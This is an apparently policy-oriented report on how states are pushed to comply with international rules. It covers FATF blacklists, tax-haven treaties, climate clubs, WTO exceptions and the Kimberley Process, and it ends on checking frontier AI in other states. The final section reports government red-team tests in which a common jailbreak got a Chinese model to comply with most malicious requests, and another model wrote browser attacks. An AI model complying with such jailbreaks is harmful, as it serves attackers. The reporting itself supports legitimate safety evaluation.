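Suppose complying costs $2 billion a year, exclusion would cost $5 billion a year and the help is worth $0.2 billion a year. If p is 0.3, the left side is 1.7, which is less than the cost of complying, so the state stays out. If p is 0.4, the left side is 2.2 and the state complies. In the table, L and A stay the same and the cost of complying varies.

| Cost of complying (C) | Compliance pays if p is above |
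|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 20 | No value of p is high enough |

The last row could describe a state that leads the field and would give up its lead by complying. Avoiding certain exclusion and receiving the help would together be worth only 5.2 to it, far less than the 20 it would lose by complying, so better verification would not change its decision. The group would have to make exclusion certain and about four times as damaging, or about ten times as damaging if p were 0.4.

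The chance p is the probability that members notice a violation multiplied by the probability that they then act on it. If they notice 60 per cent of violations and act on half of those, p is 0.3. They could raise it to 0.4 by noticing 80 per cent, or by acting on two-thirds of those they already notice. Better inspection therefore raises p only slightly when members are reluctant to impose penalties.

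Wrongly excluding complying states also weakens the threat, because compliance then protects a state less. If the group makes this mistake with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)L + A > C. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.1, the left side falls from 2.2 back to 1.7, and the state from the first example again does not comply.

The formula treats a government as one actor weighing sums of money. Real governments may refuse to comply because they don't want to be seen giving in, or may comply because one industry presses them to. They also act on their estimates of p and L, which may be wrong, so a threat can work even if carrying it out would do little harm.

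### The first blacklist, 2000–2006

For its first decade, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relied on peer pressure and did not use blacklists. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 countries and territories that it called non-cooperative in the fight against money laundering, including tiny Pacific islands, Russia and Israel. It added eight more in 2001. By June 2006 only Myanmar was still listed, and the FATF removed it that October.

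All 23 had therefore left the list in a little over six years, but this is limited evidence of success because the FATF both chose the conditions and decided when a country had met them. A government could also go a long way towards meeting them by passing laws, and some of the 23 carried out the new laws only in part.

Listed countries also faced other pressures to reform. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, so many countries that were never on the list passed similar laws in the same years. Nauru, one of the last countries to leave the list, had also faced American restrictions on its banks. Without a comparison group of similar unlisted countries, nobody can say how much of the reform the list caused.

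The financial damage from listing is also hard to detect. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, review earlier research on 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007, which found that listing had little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking. If governments reformed because of the list, they may have been responding more to the fear of losses than to actual losses.

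### Banks as enforcers

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) argues that banks enforce the FATF's standards, although the FATF itself has no power to punish governments. When the FATF lists a country, foreign banks treat the listing as information about risk. They ask more questions about payments from the country, charge more to handle them, or move their money elsewhere. Local banks and businesses then have a reason to press their own government to pass the laws the FATF wants.

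Morse describes such campaigns in Thailand and the Philippines in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. In *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of the book, Zerden (2022) points out that a listed government cannot end the pressure by lobbying the FATF, because banks decide for themselves how to treat most listed countries. The government has to persuade many private banks, and the easiest way to do that is usually to get off the list. Leaving enforcement to banks also spares the United States and other members some of the political consequences of imposing sanctions themselves.

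Morse finds that FATF listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. This is some of the best evidence that a list changes legislation, because anyone can check whether a country has such a law and when the law passed. But as Zerden points out, Morse did not test whether the FATF's standards or its list reduce illicit finance, which she acknowledges is a crucial question for further research. Criminals can also respond to stricter banks by using cryptocurrencies or informal money transfers.

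The evidence that banks withdraw is weaker than the evidence about laws. Morse compared 39 countries, ten of them listed by the FATF, between 2010 and 2015 and estimated that listing reduced cross-border bank lending to a country by about 15 per cent. The analysis left out most of the countries listed in those years because data such as debt and inflation figures were missing. In a larger sample of 47 listed countries and 88 never listed, the estimated fall is under 3 per cent and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

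Banks have reasons to give the FATF's list less weight than governments suppose. They have to consult many other lists, some of which conflict, and they buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients from specialist companies. A bank that already knows a lot about a customer learns little from hearing that the customer's country has weak laws. In field experiments, researchers posing as suspicious clients found many banks willing to do business with them, including banks in the large financial centres whose governments support the FATF most strongly.

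### How much capital a listed country loses

Kida and Paetzold looked for losses beyond bank lending, including in direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 mostly emerging and developing economies. Because many things besides listing affect investment, they started with 2,842 possible control variables, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating. They used a statistical method called the lasso to select the variables that best predicted either capital flows or listing, then estimated the effect of listing with those variables held constant.

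Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, would receive about $1.9 billion less each quarter. Direct investment fell by 3.0 per cent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent and other inflows by 3.6 per cent.

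The estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement. With a window of one quarter the fall was 4.8 per cent of GDP, and with four quarters it was 8.2 per cent. A simpler analysis of the same data showed inflows dropping sharply and then recovering, possibly because investors overreacted at first, so the loss may be large but brief. The result also rests on few cases. The final sample included 28 listed countries, and periods of grey-listing made up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations. Kida and Paetzold changed the balance of the sample in several ways and still found falls of between 6.3 and 7.5 per cent.

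A more recent estimate is much lower. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) find that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, which would be $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the example above. They also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

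Part of the difference arises because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the added effect of the formal listing decision. An evaluation lasts many months, so banks and investors can often anticipate a listing and leave early. Kida and Paetzold also saw money start to leave a few quarters before the announcement. Lagarda and Verastegui's figure excludes these early reactions, so it leaves out some of the damage that a bad evaluation does.

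Payment records support the view that listing does real but modest harm. According to Kida and Paetzold's survey of earlier research, data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, showed that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad. The number of payments they sent did not change consistently.

Countries also recover only part of the loss when they leave the list. Lagarda and Verastegui put the recovery at 40 to 70 per cent, probably because a foreign bank that has ended a relationship has to pay to set it up again. A country therefore has less incentive to comply once it is on the list than when listing is only a threat. The state in the earlier example loses 5 from exclusion and can get help worth 0.2. Compliance is worth 5.2 to it before it is excluded, but only 2.2 to 3.7 afterwards if it recovers 40 to 70 per cent of its loss.

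### Who gets listed

The FATF lists countries because their financial controls are weak, and that weakness, or a banking scandal that exposed it, might have driven investors away even without a listing. This problem affects every estimate of the effect of listing, and control variables correct for it only to the extent that the data measure such weaknesses and scandals.

Selection could also make the harm from listing look smaller than it is. Governments with the most to lose are likely to reform before the FATF lists them, so they are missing from the data on listed countries. The countries that are listed did not reform when threatened, perhaps because they expected to lose little.

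Most countries that the FATF lists are poor or middle-income. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that the FATF has listed. After the British Virgin Islands joined the list in June 2025, only three listed places were in the Global North. Zerden reports Morse's finding that the FATF has listed at least 18 official allies of the United States. But an ally is still much easier to exclude from the dollar system than the United States itself.

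Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in those more open to trade and foreign capital. A list might therefore work on a small state that hosts foreign-owned data centres and depends on foreign banks. These studies offer almost no evidence about what would happen if a group listed China or the United States.

### Tax havens after 2009

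In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 countries declared that the era of bank secrecy was over. They warned tax havens that they would face economic sanctions unless they agreed to exchange bank information with foreign tax authorities. A haven had to sign at least 12 treaties to count as compliant, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) named 42 that fell short. Within five days, all of them had promised to sign, and by the end of the year havens had signed more than 300 treaties.

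In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) used confidential figures on deposits in 13 tax havens, broken down by the depositor's country of residence. The figures included, for example, how much French residents held in Switzerland before and after the two countries agreed to exchange information. A treaty reduced such deposits by about 11 per cent, but deposits from the same country rose in havens with which it had no treaty. Two years after the campaign began, the total held in havens had not changed.

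In one case, after the French-Swiss agreement, a wealth manager advised one of the richest people in France, who had $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts, to move the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. None of the three had agreed to exchange information with France. She brought the money home only after recordings of their conversations became public.

Tax havens could easily meet the G20's test without giving up much business. The test was based on the number of treaties signed, so havens signed treaties with each other. These made up almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009. Under the treaties, a tax authority could also only request information about a particular person, and it needed grounds for suspicion. The United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank admitted in 2008 that it had over 19,000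 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Each haven that complied made holding out more profitable for the others, because some of its customers moved to them. This raises C in the formula. Suppose a haven has a compliance cost of 2, with L at 5 and A at 0.2, and then attracts business worth another 1 from havens that have signed. Its compliance cost rises to 3, because it would lose the new business too, and the group now needs a p above 0.56 instead of 0.36. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that a single agreement covering all havens would work better than separate treaties signed one after another.

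Johannesen and Zucman's data cover deposits but not shares or bonds, and do not separate households evading tax from companies keeping cash abroad. Some owners hide behind shell companies, so a deposit that seems to belong to someone in Panama may belong to someone in France. Others may have left their money where it was and started to declare it, though Johannesen and Zucman found no sign of this in Swiss records. The figures end in mid-2011, before governments began to exchange bank information automatically, so they do not show the effect of a stricter standard.

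### Do treaties with penalties work better?

In a 2022 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies that measured the effects of international treaties. They concluded that most treaties, except those on trade and finance, had failed to produce their intended effects. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties in other fields more effective.

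This finding favours the enforcement theory of Downs and colleagues over the view that states mainly need help to comply. The support is limited, however, because governments do not add penalties to treaties at random. They may accept penalties only where they already want the rules to work. Trade and finance treaties also often bring members direct profits, which could explain their success without any penalty. The studies mostly examine how treaties affect the states that accept them, so they do not show that penalties would bring in a state that has refused to join.

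### The climate club

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus modelled what it would take to get countries to join a climate agreement. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to others, so each country would like the others to act without it. In his proposed climate club, members would apply at least a minimum carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

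Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated whether each would do better inside or outside a club. A club was stable if no member wanted to leave and no outsider wanted to join. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no effective club was stable. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent was enough for broad participation. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff was far from enough.

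A more demanding club needs much larger penalties. Suppose a country exports $100 billion of goods a year to the club, a 3 per cent tariff would cost it $3 billion, and a carbon price of $25 would cost it $1 billion a year. If the carbon price doubles, the country cuts emissions by about twice as much and the average cut costs twice as much, so the total cost rises about fourfold to $4 billion, which is more than the tariff would cost.

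| Carbon price per tonne | Cost of joining (illustrative) | Tariff needed to make joining worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $1 billion | Above 1% |
| $50 | $4 billion | Above 4% |
| $100 | $16 billion | Above 16% |

A tariff is more likely to be applied than a blacklist that depends on the choices of private banks, because customs officers collect it on every shipment from a non-member. The probability of a penalty, p, is therefore close to 1. A modest tariff can also benefit the countries that impose it by pushing down the pre-tariff prices that foreign sellers charge. Members then have less reason to back out of punishing an outsider than they would with a sanction that also hurts them.

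Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with their own tariffs. If they did, membership would cost more and the club could shrink or break up. He also had estimates of what cutting emissions would cost each region, but nobody has comparable estimates for AI safety commitments. The model is still largely untested. The G7 governments launched a Climate Club in 2022, but it imposes no tariff on outsiders. The closest real case is the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, which came with an offer of money.

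A club also needs a large enough market. Of the nine governments that signed the Paris declaration on AI, Finland, France and the Netherlands cannot set their own tariffs, because the European Union decides trade policy for its members. The others could impose tariffs, but one from Norway or Bahrain would hardly affect US or Chinese decisions.

### What trade law allows

A uniform tariff on non-members would break current trade rules, and Nordhaus accepted that governments would have to change them. For trade in goods, World Trade Organization (WTO) members follow the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under it, a government must generally treat every WTO member as well as it treats the most favoured one. It must also keep certain tariffs within the limits it has promised, and it generally may not ban imports or exports. A separate agreement covers services, which would include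 access to an AI model over the internet, but many of its obligations depend on which services each government has agreed to open to foreign firms.

Members cannot justify a trade restriction as punishment for a non-member breaking their AI agreement, because a state has no duty under an agreement it did not accept. International law allows countermeasures, such as suspending a trade obligation, against a state that has violated a duty. Members of the agreement may take unfriendly steps that were already lawful, such as ending voluntary aid, but to restrict trade with a WTO member they need an exception in the trade rules.

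One set of exceptions covers public safety. Article XX of the GATT permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, and the services agreement adds exceptions for public order and for enforcing safety laws. The government has to show that its restriction helps reduce the danger and that no reasonable, less restrictive measure would work as well. The restriction also may not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. A ban on foreign models that nobody has tested for dangerous abilities might meet these conditions, but a tariff on cars from a country that does not test its AI models almost certainly would not.

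This requirement limits the size of the penalty. Members can restrict the dangerous product more easily than the rest of an outsider's trade, so L may be no larger than what the outsider's AI companies earn in members' markets. That could be enough to persuade a company to accept testing, but much too little to persuade its government to give up a strategic lead.

A dispute over shrimp shows how a trade restriction based on another country's rules can survive a legal challenge. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, because American officials had demanded essentially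 the same methods everywhere and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. The United States then agreed to certify programmes that used different methods but were comparably effective, and tried to negotiate with the affected countries. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban against a challenge from Malaysia.

An AI group that certifies foreign regulation would be easier to defend if it followed the same approach. It could require a result, such as competent independent testing before release, and let each country decide which agency does the testing. It would also have to give non-members a real chance to negotiate and qualify. Refusing certification simply because a government had not joined the group would look much more like arbitrary discrimination.

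The national security exception in Article XXI gives governments more freedom. It lets them take action they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests, but only in certain cases, including when the action concerns trade in goods that supply a military or is taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government alone decides when the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, when it reviewed Russian restrictions on goods travelling from Ukraine through Russia. It ruled that panels can check whether an emergency exists, found that one did, and accepted Russia's measures.

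In 2022, another WTO panel rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because it found no emergency of the required kind. A defence based on general worry about advanced AI might fail for the same reason, while one based on a serious attack by a foreign AI system would be stronger. Also in 2022, China brought a WTO complaint about American controls on chip exports, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge national security issues.

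Losing such a case may have few immediate consequences. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which leaves the ruling without legal force unless the two sides have agreed on another procedure. The United States did this after losing the steel and aluminium cases. An outsider hit by a doubtful AI restriction might therefore retaliate directly instead of bringing a case, a response that Nordhaus left out of his model.

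## When does this way of securing compliance fail?

Evaluations, grants and blacklists have often changed a country's laws without changing what its firms do. They have also failed against Russia, which had supporters among the members, and North Korea, which had little left to lose. The diamond trade standard left out some of the worst abuses, and banks have cut off migrants and charities that had done nothing wrong. Some rich members break rules that they press other countries to follow.

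### Laws that firms ignore

The share of countries with satisfactory laws under the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rose from 36 to 76 per cent in about a decade, according to FATF figures reported by CoinGeek. The share rated satisfactory on effectiveness was only 21 per cent. These figures reflect evaluators' judgments, but researchers have also tested one of the rules directly by trying to get firms to break it.

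Shell companies exist on paper and do no business of their own. If the firm that sells one never checks who the buyer is, police can trace dirty money to the company but no further. FATF standards therefore require countries to make sure the authorities can find the real owner.

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. In each email, they asked what forming a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. They counted a reply as compliant if the firm wanted a certified copy of an official photo document, and as non-compliant if it offered a company without asking for any document.

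They also varied the emails at random. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In others he worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country, or for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia while holding the passport of a country associated with terrorism. Some emails mentioned the FATF's rule or the penalties for breaking it, and some offered extra money for confidentiality.

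Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries or 8 in the rich countries of the OECD to get one offer of an untraceable company. A later paper puts the figure for rich countries at about 10, which still makes their firms the least compliant of the three groups.

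Firms in eight of the countries that received at least 25 emails never offered an untraceable company. Three of the eight (the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Israel) had been on the FATF's first blacklist in 2000. Most US firms did not answer, but 41.5 per cent of those that did asked for no documents, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Only ten US replies met the full standard.

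Ignorance does not explain these results, because firms that read about the FATF's rule in the email were no more likely to follow it. Poverty does not explain them either, because firms in developing countries complied more often than those in rich ones. Mentioning FATF penalties also made no significant difference. But firms do seem to respond to an authority with direct power over them. When the email told American firms that their own tax authority enforced disclosure, the share offering an untraceable company fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent.

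The apparent terrorist financier needed about 18 approaches abroad, compared with 11 or 12 for the ordinary customer. The customer who looked corrupt had no more trouble than the ordinary one. Offering extra money made firms less likely to demand certified documents, but no more likely to ask for no documents.

The researchers bought no companies, so the experiment measured only offers, and some firms might have asked for documents later. Firms that did not reply might have been avoiding a suspicious customer, but when the researchers sent them a harmless enquiry from another address, more than 90 per cent ignored that too.

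*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021. Offers without any identity check rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of approaches, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The two rounds covered different pools of firms, so the decline may not be real, but compliance had not visibly improved after a decade of stricter rules.

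They also compared firms' conduct in the first round with an index of each jurisdiction's laws. Stricter laws went with better conduct but accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation. Among the major centres, the United States was the clearest case of firms doing worse than the law would suggest. Pressure on havens seems to have improved firms' conduct as well as the laws, but a group that looks only at a jurisdiction's laws will often be wrong about how its firms behave.

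### Russia and the consensus rule

The FATF began restricting Russia's role after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to Vixio's *FATF Suspends Russia Membership, Adds Nigeria, South Africa To Greylist*, the FATF barred Russia that June from leadership roles and from decisions on standards, governance and membership, and in October from its project teams. In February 2023 it suspended Russia's membership, the first suspension in its history.

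The FATF suspended Russia because of the war, reports of arms trade with states under UN sanctions, and cyberattacks from Russia, according to a statement that FATF (2024) republished a year later. The suspension did not follow from a bad evaluation, as evaluators had been fairly positive about Russia's controls in 2019. Russia still has to follow the standards and pay its dues, and it keeps its full rights in the Eurasian Group, its regional body.

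Russia's financial watchdog responded that the suspension placed no restrictions on banks in Russia or abroad, the state news agency TASS reported in *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists*. The watchdog was right about this. A suspended government loses its voice in the FATF, but when the FATF blacklists a country, it tells banks everywhere to treat that country as dangerous.

Ukraine therefore asked the FATF to blacklist Russia. It argued that Russia had given two blacklisted states a way back into the world economy by supplying oil to North Korea in exchange for military support and buying ballistic missiles from Iran. Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* explains that the FATF can blacklist a country only if all its members agree. In October 2024 they did not agree. Ukranews' *Russia not included in "black list" of FATF* cites three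 sources who told Reuters that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were opposed.

TASS reported that the FATF had found no objective grounds for listing Russia. The Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *FATF Upholds Russia’s Membership Suspension; Fails to Blacklist* describes the evidence as overwhelming. Both accounts come from parties to the war, and the failure of the FATF's members to agree does not show which is right. It does show how much the outcome depends on the default. States need a consensus to block a proposal from the regional experts, but Ukraine needed a consensus to get any action, so a few objections were enough to stop it.

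The suspension was still in force in June 2026, but the FATF had stopped issuing separate statements about Russia, according to OBOZ.UA's *Почему Россия выпала из поля зрения FATF* (2026). Some members have acted on their own, including the European Commission, which put Russia on its list of high-risk countries in 2025, according to Вести.ru's *FATF*. An FATF blacklisting would probably have changed little for European and American banks, which already had sanctions to apply. It might have mattered more to banks in countries without sanctions, several of whose governments reportedly objected to it.

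### An outsider with little left to lose

North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and subject to the FATF's call for countermeasures since 2011, but it has not given up its nuclear weapons or brought its financial controls up to the FATF's standard.

Once members have cut off everything they can, a further threat of exclusion (L in the earlier formula) adds almost nothing, and better detection makes no difference. Only help that outweighs what the state would lose by complying could then change its decision. For a government that believes its survival depends on nuclear weapons, hardly any offer would be enough.

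North Korea has other sources of goods and money. China accounts for the great majority of its recorded trade. Russia has become a second partner since 2022, and its need for shells and soldiers gives it a reason to ignore the sanctions. North Korea also steals, and the US Federal Bureau of Investigation blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the Bybit exchange in February 2025.

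Exclusion has also made North Korea harder to check. The country admits no financial evaluators, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions for 15 years. The sanctions probably still make it slower and more expensive for North Korea to buy parts and move money. That may justify keeping them to contain the country, but not as a way to win its compliance.

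### Diamonds that the definition leaves out

Governments, diamond companies and campaign groups set up the Kimberley Process in 2003 to stop rebel armies in countries such as Angola and Sierra Leone from paying for wars with diamonds. Each participating government certifies that its exports of rough diamonds are free of "conflict diamonds", and participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, this restriction gives outsiders a strong reason to join, and nearly all producing countries have joined.

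The Kimberley Process has worked when trade figures revealed a breach. In 2004 it expelled the Republic of the Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could plausibly mine. The country lost its legal market and improved its controls, and the participants readmitted it in 2007.

In late 2008, Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields from small-scale miners and killed more than 200 people, according to Human Rights Watch. But the Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements use to finance wars against legitimate governments. The killers in Marange were government soldiers, so the diamonds fell outside the definition.

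Participants restricted exports from Marange in 2009, citing mainly smuggling and weak controls, which the scheme's rules cover. They let exports resume in November 2011. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped to start the scheme, left it the following month. Once exports resumed, a Zimbabwean certificate could be accurate in every detail and still mislead a buyer who took it to mean that nobody had been killed for the stone.

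This gap came from the definition, so better inspection would not have closed it. Governments had accepted the definition partly because it was aimed at their enemies, and a wider one would have exposed some governments to expulsion. Since the participants decide by consensus, those governments can block a change, and a review that ended in 2019 produced no agreement on a new definition. China's missile pledge of 1994 had a similar gap because it covered complete missiles but not their components. In both cases, the narrow commitment was easier to agree on but did not cover much of the harm.

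### Banks that cut off the wrong people

The FATF relies on banks to put pressure on weakly regulated countries, but it does not choose which customers they drop. In 2013 the British bank Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, the largest serving Somalia. Somalis abroad were sending home more than $1 billion a year, which many families needed for food and school fees. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure. Somalia was not on an FATF list at the time, so the case shows that a general fear of money laundering penalties can lead banks to drop customers even without the added pressure of a listing.

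Charities have had similar trouble. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported problems with their banks, most often delayed transfers and higher fees.

Banks have a financial reason to behave this way. TD Bank processed more than $400 million for a laundering network without reporting it in time and paid about $3.1 billion in penalties, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). Suppose a money-transfer firm's account earns a bank $50,000 a year. If keeping the account adds more than a 1 in 62,000 chance per year of a $3.1 billion penalty, the bank is better off closing it. Few banks can measure a risk that small, so many avoid the whole category of customer.

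The harm can continue after a government has done what the FATF asked. Monaco, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo stayed on the European Union's separate list after they left the grey list, so European banks still had to apply stricter checks, according to Мінфін's *FATF виключила Монако та ще три країни із «сірого списку»* (2026). Cutting people off from registered firms can also defeat the purpose of the rules, because a family may send cash with a traveller instead, and nobody keeps a record of it.

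The FATF has acknowledged the problem. Since 2014 it has told banks to judge customers case by case instead of dropping whole groups. In 2016 it withdrew its description of non-profit organizations as particularly vulnerable to terrorist abuse, and in 2023 it told governments to keep their measures on such organizations proportionate to the risk. In June 2026 it aligned its rule on terrorist financing sanctions with UN exemptions for humanitarian aid and basic needs, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026). Its more lenient listing criteria for poor countries should also keep some of them off the list.

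The easier criteria will probably help most, because they remove the signal that banks react to. The other changes are instructions to governments and banks to be reasonable, but they don't pay for checks on small customers or protect a bank that makes an honest mistake. Some banks will keep closing good accounts as long as one bad account can cost them far more than thousands of good ones earn.

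### Members that miss their own standard

The United States helped write the FATF's rule on company ownership but has had trouble complying with it ever since. In 2016, evaluators found "serious gaps" that kept authorities from getting ownership information in time (FATF, *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, 2016). In 2021, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to report their owners to the Treasury. The FATF then raised the American rating on the rule from non-compliant to largely compliant (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024).

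In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies and citizens from beneficial ownership reporting. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already filed, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026). In its new evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December, the FATF rated ownership transparency as low, according to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026).

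The United States now has a three-year roadmap and closer follow-up but is not on the grey list, unlike the British Virgin Islands, where foreigners also set up large numbers of companies. Findley, Gullo and colleagues call this kind of contrast a double standard, in which large, rich states break rules that smaller and poorer ones have to obey.

The usual reply is that the FATF now evaluates members and non-members by the same method. The American result is consistent with that. According to ABC Color, evaluators rated nine of the 11 outcomes high or substantial and 30 of the 40 Recommendations compliant or largely compliant. The United States therefore had two weak outcomes and ten weak Recommendations, well below the nine outcomes or 15 Recommendations that lead to referral. *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says* (Jarvis 2026) quotes the evaluators as calling the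 American system "mature and highly capable".

Other rich members have come closer to the limit. Canada had five moderate outcomes and none rated low, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). A draft report on Austria, described in *FATF Gray-Lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea*, rated two outcomes low and six moderate. One more moderate rating would have been enough to refer Austria, so a single rating in the final negotiations can decide whether a country in that position is referred.

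The FATF has grey-listed at least two of its own members, South Africa and, from 2021 to 2024, Türkiye. The current rules are stricter for members in one respect, because a referred member goes into active review however small its economy is. But no G7 state has been on the grey list.

The reply is therefore sound under the FATF's method, but that method counts weaknesses without weighing how much harm they do abroad. A low rating on ownership counts the same for the United States, whose companies criminals anywhere can use, as for a country whose companies foreigners have no interest in using. A small state can be listed for scoring badly on many points, while a large state avoids listing despite a single gap that does more harm to other countries. The FATF could answer much of the criticism by giving extra weight to failures that harm other countries, though its most powerful members would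 have to agree.

Selective enforcement does not seem to have stopped outsiders from complying. Havens tightened their rules while some of the states pressing them did not, and firms in the havens behaved better than firms in those states in the first experiment. Selective enforcement mainly undermined the purpose of the rules, because a customer turned away by a firm in Jersey could try one in Delaware.

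### Conditions for success

The successes and failures suggest six conditions under which outside pressure and help are likely to work. No case tested any of them separately. The Montreal Protocol met nearly all of them, so its success does not show which were necessary.

| Condition | Case that supports it | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An observable duty | Oil tankers: inspectors could see whether a ship had separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect | Ports could also detain ships that lacked a certificate |
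| A valued benefit that can be withheld | Aviation: Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating | It is one country, and the United States decided when it had improved |
| Few alternative suppliers | Tax havens: deposits moved to havens that had not agreed to share information | It shows failure without the condition, not success with it |
| An outsider whose obstacle is capacity | Ozone: developing countries phased out CFCs with money and training from the Multilateral Fund | They also faced a trade ban if they stayed outside |
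| Members who comply | Shell companies: American firms went on offering what firms in several havens refused | The havens improved anyway |
| Time to repeat the cycle | Public health: the gap between states' own scores and experts' scores fell from 20 points to 6 over about six years | The reporting form changed, and so did the group of states |

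## What can be checked about frontier AI in another state, and by whom?

Other states can easily observe only some parts of frontier AI. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published the weights, but a model that a company uses only internally can remain unknown to everyone else, including the company's own government. How much the members of an agreement can learn about a state outside it therefore depends largely on whose consent they need.

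In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues expect that checks made without a state's cooperation would show the broad shape of its activity, such as its investment in chips and electricity supply. They do not expect these checks to show reliably what the state's computers are doing.

### Testing foreign models without permission

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a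 way of getting round a model's safeguards. The figure for the American models was 8 per cent.

CAISI has also checked a developer's claims about its own model. DeepSeek reported figures that placed V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about eight months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a public set of science questions, compared with 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but 44 compared with 60 on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to show that it was running the model correctly.

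CAISI combines many tests into one score using a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the model's chance of solving the task depends on the gap between them. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

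The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the model's weights from a public website and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or filter the answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall abilities similar to those of an American model released six months earlier. The model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved writing attacks on browser software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models tested. CAISI's test was the better source on cyber abilities and safeguards because Z.ai had published no results on either.

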